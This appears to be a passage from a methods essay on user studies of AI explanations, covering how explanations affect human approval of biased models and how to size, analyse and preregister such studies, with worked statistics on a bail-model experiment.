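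Decisions can become fairer by one measure without becoming more accurate. Suppose the AI labels 60 women as teachers, but half of them are professors. If participants suspect bias and override ten of these labels at random, they will on average correct five errors and introduce five new ones. They will mislabel fewer women professors as teachers than the AI did, but more women teachers as professors, so the total number of errors stays the same.

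Schoeffer and colleagues found that the gap in error rates between women and men shrank when explanations highlighted gendered words and grew when they highlighted job-related words. The second result is more worrying for a court, because an explanation that looked reasonable led people to reinforce the stereotypes in the advice. Goyal and colleagues add, in their account of the experiment, that participants also overrode the AI when doing so made the outcome less fair. The smaller gap is therefore a net result of helpful and harmful changes.

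In both experiments, people rated a model as less fair when an explanation revealed that it used gender. But their decisions moved towards the model's bias in the lending study and against it in the biography study. The form of the explanation might be responsible. The biography explanations highlighted gendered words, which are plainly irrelevant to whether someone is a professor. In the lending charts, gender was one of six bars, so participants could point to the others to justify rejecting a woman. One participant defended a rejection by citing the many negatives "aside from gender".

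That is only a guess, because the tasks and the fairness measures also differed. A researcher could test it by showing one group only the lending model's gender bar and another group the full chart, with the same predictions for both. If the group that saw only the bar reversed more rejections of women, the other features in the full chart would be giving people a reason to go along with the bias.

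## Sample size and statistical analysis

Lakkaraju and Bastani report an approval percentage for each of the four arms in the bail study, but no arm sizes, confidence intervals or significance tests. To judge how reliable the percentages are, a reader has to work out how many students were in each arm. The counts, intervals and p-values in the next part are reconstructed from the published percentages.

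### The bail result, recalculated

The percentages fit 1 of 11 students, 1 of 10, 7 of 10 and 8 of 9. The paper gives the last as 88%, though 8 of 9 is 88.9%. Seven of eight would also round to 88%, but the ratio to the true-model arm would then be 9.6, not the reported 9.8. The group sizes add up to 40, but 41 students took part, so one answer is missing.

| What participants saw | Would deploy the model | 95% interval |
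|---|---|---|
| The model's own rules | 1 of 11 | 2% to 38% |
| Explanation with both pairs | 1 of 10 | 2% to 40% |
| Explanation with neither pair | 7 of 10 | 40% to 89% |
| Explanation with the desired pair only | 8 of 9 | 57% to 98% |

An interval shows which approval rates, among all students like these, are compatible with the answers of the few who took part. These are Wilson intervals. If $\hat p$ is the share who approved and $n$ the size of the arm, the interval contains every true rate $p$ for which

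$$|\hat p - p| \le 1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}.$$

The better-known textbook formula puts $\hat p$ in place of $p$ under the square root. It works badly in small groups, and for the true-model arm it would give an impossible range of −8% to 26%.

The ratio of 9.8 has a 95% interval of about 1.5 to 64. The interval is so wide because only one student in the true-model arm said yes. If a second student in that arm had said yes, the ratio would have been 4.9. The estimated difference between the two arms is more precise, at about 80 percentage points with an interval of roughly 37 to 92.

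Fisher's exact test calculates how often chance alone would produce a gap at least this large. Eleven students read the rules and nine saw the most persuasive explanation, and nine of these 20 approved the model. If the material made no difference, the same nine would have approved whatever they saw. There are 167,960 ways to choose which nine of the 20 students see the explanation, and only 100 of them put eight or more of the approvers in that group. Another 55 produce a result at least as unlikely in the other direction. The p-value is therefore 155/167,960, or about 0.0009.

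| Comparison | Approvals | p |
|---|---|---|
| Model's rules and desired pair only | 1 of 11, 8 of 9 | 0.0009 |
| Both pairs and desired pair only | 1 of 10, 8 of 9 | 0.001 |
| Model's rules and neither pair | 1 of 11, 7 of 10 | 0.008 |
| Neither pair and desired pair only | 7 of 10, 8 of 9 | 0.58 |
| Race and gender visible and hidden (all four arms) | 2 of 21, 15 of 19 | 0.00001 |

The evidence that hiding race and gender raised approval is strong, even with so few students. The second row is the cleanest test, because the same program produced both explanations and both included the desired features. The missing student could not overturn the main result, because p would be no higher than 0.002 whichever of the two first-row arms the student belonged to and whatever the student answered.

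The size of the rise in approval is far less certain. A true difference of 40 points would still be serious for a court, but it would be half the difference in the headline figures.

The added effect of the desired features is unproven. Approval was 19 percentage points higher with them, but the interval runs from about 19 points lower to 51 points higher. The result of the follow-up in which students questioned the model is also imprecise, because one approval out of six is compatible with a true rate anywhere from 3% to 56%.

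### How many experts a comparison needs

A researcher who wants to settle whether the desired features matter has to decide how large a difference the study should be able to find. **Power** is the probability that a study gives a significant result if the true difference is of that size. Most researchers aim for 80%. For approval rates $p_1$ and $p_2$ and a 5% significance level, the number of people needed in each arm is roughly

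$$n = \frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,[\,p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)\,]}{(p_1-p_2)^2}.$$

The 1.96 comes from the significance level and the 0.84 from the power. With rates of 70% and 88.9%, the formula gives 68 people per arm. A study using Fisher's test, which is more cautious, needs about 81. With arms of ten and nine, as in the bail study, Fisher's test would detect this difference only about 6% of the time. The p-value of 0.58 is therefore almost no evidence about whether the desired features matter.

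Even 68 could be too few, because the 19-point difference is a rough estimate from 19 people. If the true rates were 70% and 80%, the study would need about 290 people per arm. The comparison with the true-model arm needs far fewer people. Even if the real gap were near the bottom of its interval, with approval at 20% and 57% for instance, 24 people per arm would be enough.

Many researchers plan around a conventional effect size instead. *Explanation Navigator* (2026), a study of how people misread explanations, assumed a "medium" effect of $f = 0.25$ and calculated that it needed 53 people in each of six conditions. He et al. assumed the same value for their experiment on loan applications. With two equal groups, $f = 0.25$ means that the averages differ by half a standard deviation. For a yes/no question on which opinion is evenly split, that is about 25 percentage points. The convention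 makes the calculation easy, but it isn't based on what a court or hospital would consider important. If a 15-point rise in approval of a biased model would worry a court, the study should be large enough to detect a rise of that size.

Studies with experts rarely reach these numbers. *Human-Centered Explainability in Interactive Information Systems* (2025) reviewed 121 user studies and found samples of 3 to 680 people, with an average of 95. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 51 studies in which clinicians evaluated explanations. The median was only ten clinicians per study, about as many as in one arm of the bail study.

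Ud Din and colleagues rated any study with fewer than ten clinicians as having a high risk of bias, whatever its design, though they admit that the threshold is somewhat arbitrary. A small sample makes a result imprecise but does not by itself bias it. Bias arises when journals and researchers favour significant findings, because a small study can reach significance only if the observed difference is large. Published small studies therefore tend to overestimate effects.

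### When experts are scarce

Using fewer arms is the simplest way to get more statistical power from a small sample. By the formula above, four arms of ten can reliably detect a rise in approval from 10% to about 61%, while two arms of 20 can detect a rise from 10% to about 47%. (Fisher's test would need somewhat larger gaps.) But with fewer arms, the researcher must give up some questions. Two arms can show that an explanation conceals a fault, for example, but not which of its features persuaded people.

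A graded answer also gives more information than a yes or no. If trust follows a bell curve and people say yes when their trust is above the middle of the curve, a study that records only yes or no needs about 57% more participants than one that records trust itself. A yes-or-no question loses even more information when nearly everyone gives the same answer, as in most of the bail arms. A rating from 1 to 7 avoids most of this loss.

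A study can recruit experts from several hospitals or law schools. One study in the review by Ud Din and colleagues had 46 clinicians at six hospitals, more than most single departments could supply. The researcher should randomise within each site, so that every hospital contributes people to every arm. If three hospitals saw one explanation and three saw another, differences in training between hospitals could look like an effect of the explanation, and the study would in effect have six participants.

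Each expert can also judge many cases. In another study from the same review, 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans under three conditions. Their accuracy was 82.5% without AI, 87.7% with its predictions, and 88.5% with both predictions and explanations. The gain from adding explanations was not significant. This design yields many more decisions than asking each surgeon for a single verdict, but the analysis has to account for which surgeon made each decision.

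### Forty answers from one person

Forty answers from one person are not worth forty answers from forty people. A lawyer who is inclined to trust software will probably trust it on most cases, so her second answer is partly predictable from her first. Let $m$ be the number of answers per person and $r$ the correlation between two answers from the same person. When each person is in only one arm, the variance of an arm's average is larger than it would be with independent answers by a factor called the **design effect**:

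$$1+(m-1)r.$$

With 40 answers per person and a correlation of 0.2 between them, the design effect is 8.8, so each person contributes as much information as 4.5 independent answers. The next table shows how quickly the benefit of extra cases shrinks at this correlation.

| Answers per person | Design effect | Equivalent independent answers per person |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 5 | 1.8 | 2.8 |
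| 10 | 2.8 | 3.6 |
| 20 | 4.8 | 4.2 |
| 40 | 8.8 | 4.5 |

Each person can provide at most $1/r$, or five, independent answers' worth of information, however many cases the researcher adds. Still, a comparison that needs 68 experts per arm with one decision each would need only about 20 per arm with ten decisions each. But those decisions would be about individual defendants, so they would not answer the bail study's question about whether to adopt the model.

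Ignoring the design effect makes results look more certain than they are. Fan and colleagues collected 40 trust ratings from each of 205 people but treated the ratings as independent in part of their analysis. This matters most where they compare different groups, such as younger and older participants. If the correlation between ratings from the same person were 0.2, their 8,200 ratings would provide only as much information for such a comparison as about 930 independent ratings.

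When each lawyer is compared with themselves, their general trust in software cancels out, so the variance of the difference is only $1-r$ times what it would be with independent answers. An analysis that treats the answers as independent will therefore usually be too cautious, unless lawyers differ in how they react to the explanation. If it persuades half of them and puts off the other half, the average effect depends heavily on which lawyers took part, and adding more cases per lawyer will not reduce that dependence.

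### Participants and cases in one model

The easiest correct way to analyze a between-person study is to reduce each person's data to one number. Spitzer and colleagues did this in their main analysis by calculating each radiologist's accuracy over 20 patients and comparing the averages between groups. Their tests therefore used 101 data points, one per radiologist, rather than all 2,020 diagnoses.

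Averaging across radiologists evens out the differences between them, but not the differences between patients. In the group that saw step-by-step reasoning, the AI was wrong about only four patients. The 23 radiologists in that group made 92 decisions about those patients, but if one of the four had an unusually deceptive scan, all 23 would have struggled with it. Recruiting another hundred radiologists would show more precisely how doctors respond to these four patients, but not how they respond to others.

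A **mixed-effects model** handles both sources of variation together. For a study in which experts decide whether to follow a model's label, it could take the form

$$\log\frac{P_{ij}}{1-P_{ij}} = \beta_0+\beta_1 x_{ij}+u_i+w_j.$$

Here $P_{ij}$ is the probability that expert $i$ follows the label on case $j$, and $x_{ij}$ is 1 if she saw the misleading explanation and 0 otherwise. The term $u_i$ is her general tendency to follow the model, and $w_j$ is the tendency of case $j$ to make people follow it. The analysis estimates how widely the $u$ and $w$ terms vary and accounts for this variation in the uncertainty of $\beta_1$, the effect of the explanation. If $\beta_1$ is 0.69, the explanation doubles the odds that a given expert follows the label on a given case.

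This version assumes that the explanation has the same effect on every expert and in every case. The researcher can relax this assumption by letting $\beta_1$ vary between experts, between cases, or both, and usually should when each expert sees both conditions. Otherwise, the analysis will ignore differences between experts, such as when an explanation persuades some lawyers and puts others off.

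Spitzer and colleagues fitted a mixed-effects model as a check and report that it agreed with their main results. Such models need a reasonable number of both people and cases. Eight clinicians, as in the insulin study, allow only a rough estimate of how much clinicians vary, and a complicated model will not make up for the missing data. A plot of each clinician's results is often more useful at that size.

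### When a difference is not significant

In the hospital trial, the gain from explanations when predictions were biased was 2.3 percentage points, with a 95% interval from −2.7 to 7.2. The gain was not significant, but the data are compatible with a gain of 7 points, so the result does not show that the heatmaps made no difference.

*Beyond “Non-Significant” Results* notes that this mistake persists in publications and conference presentations despite repeated warnings, and suggests that this is partly because researchers often do need to show that an effect is absent. A test can show that a difference is too small to matter, though not that it is exactly zero.

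The researcher first sets an **equivalence margin**, the smallest difference she would care about. She then runs the two tests described in *Equivalence Tests* (Lakens, 2017). One checks whether the data rule out a difference at or above the upper margin, and the other whether they rule out a difference at or below the lower one. If the data rule out both, she can treat the two conditions as practically equivalent. With a 5% level for each test, this is the same as checking whether the 90% confidence interval for the difference lies entirely inside the margins.

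The hospital trial's 90% interval, calculated from the published 95% interval, is about −1.9 to 6.4 points. With a margin of ±5 points, the trial does not establish equivalence. It would with a margin of ±7 points, but a researcher who chose that margin after seeing the interval would be choosing it to get that result.

The margin should depend on how large an effect matters in the setting. *Making 'null effects' informative* gives an example from back pain, which patients rate on a 100-millimetre line. Researchers use a margin of 9 millimetres because patients whose ratings improve by that much say they feel slightly better instead of the same. A hospital could ask how many extra correct diagnoses would justify the cost of heatmaps. A court might accept an explanation format for a bail model only if it raised approval of biased models by less than 10 points.

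Showing that two explanations have equivalent effects requires many participants. If 80% of experts would approve a model with either explanation, a researcher would need about 275 people per arm to show with 80% power that the approval rates differ by less than 10 percentage points. Few studies of judges or radiologists could recruit that many, so most will have to report the confidence interval and state which differences it does not rule out.

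### Choosing the main outcome in advance

A study that measures trust, willingness to deploy, approval of the features, fairness and satisfaction gives the researcher five chances to find something. If none of the measures truly differed and the tests were independent, the chance of at least one significant result at the 5% level would be

$$1-0.95^5 \approx 23\%.$$

Real measures are correlated, so the figure would be somewhat lower, but the researcher should still name one main outcome and one main comparison before she collects data. For a study like the one on bail, these could be the yes/no verdict and the comparison of the misleading-explanation arm with the true-model arm. She can then use the other measures only to help explain the main result.

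If several comparisons matter equally, the researcher can use a stricter significance threshold for each, most simply by dividing 0.05 by the number of tests. He et al. used a threshold of 0.0125 because they were testing several hypotheses, and planned for 244 people in four groups. The same calculation at 0.05 gives 180, so the correction added 64 people. The four bail arms allow six pairwise comparisons, which makes the threshold 0.0083. Both misleading explanations still differ significantly from the true-model arm at that threshold, though the one with neither pair does so only narrowly.

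In their radiology experiment, Spitzer and colleagues report that step-by-step reasoning outperformed no AI ($p = 0.001$), a list of diagnoses ($p = 0.004$) and a single diagnosis with little explanation ($p = 0.040$). They also compared the other two formats with no AI and found no significant difference. After a standard correction for these five comparisons, only the first two results remain significant. The third comparison best isolates the value of an explanation, since both groups saw one recommended diagnosis.

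Preregistration makes such choices visible. Before seeing any data, the researcher posts the hypotheses, main outcome, sample size, exclusion rules and analysis on a public site with a date. Spitzer and colleagues did this for their hypotheses and exclusion rules. The plan should also say when recruitment will stop. Experts tend to enrol slowly, so the researcher may be tempted to test the result every few weeks and stop once it is significant. Testing five times, at evenly spaced points in data collection, raises the chance of a false positive from 5% to about 14%.

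Registration protects against these problems only if it happens before data collection. The hospital trial finished collecting data in January 2023, but its registry entry first appeared that October, according to the copy on trials.co. The investigators may have fixed their plan earlier in another document, but the entry is not evidence that they did. The entry lists accuracy averaged over all three diagnoses as the main outcome and accuracy for each diagnosis separately as a secondary one. Either is defensible as the main outcome, but accuracy for each diagnosis more directly tests whether explanations protect against a bias, because each biased model was biased about only one diagnosis.

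### Exclusions and missing participants

Online studies often include attention checks, such as an instruction to pick a particular answer, and exclude people who fail. In the radiology experiment, the check came in the survey after the 20 patients. By then, the type of advice could have affected who was still paying attention, so excluding people who failed could distort the comparison, just as uneven dropout can. A check before random assignment avoids this problem because the arm cannot affect who passes.

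Exclusions also reduce the planned sample. *Explanation Navigator* needed 318 people, recruited 320 and kept 316. Missing the target by two is harmless, but expert panels lose far more. About 35% of the radiologists who consented did not reach the final analysis. At that rate, a researcher who needs 68 experts per arm should recruit about 105.

The main analysis should keep participants in their assigned arms and include everyone who gave a verdict, even those who failed a later attention check. A second analysis can exclude those who failed. The study should report any disagreement between the two analyses.

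The researcher can calculate how much missing verdicts could change the result. In a hypothetical example, 40 experts are assigned to read a misleading explanation and 40 to read the model's rules, and ten in each arm drop out. Of those who finish, 27 of 30 approve the model after the explanation and 3 of 30 after the rules, a difference of 80 points. The worst case for the researcher's hypothesis is that all ten missing people in the first arm would have rejected the model and all ten in the second would have approved it. Approval would then be 27 of 40 and 13 of 40, still a difference of 35 points. A small enough effect would disappear in this worst case, and the researcher would need to follow up with the people who left.
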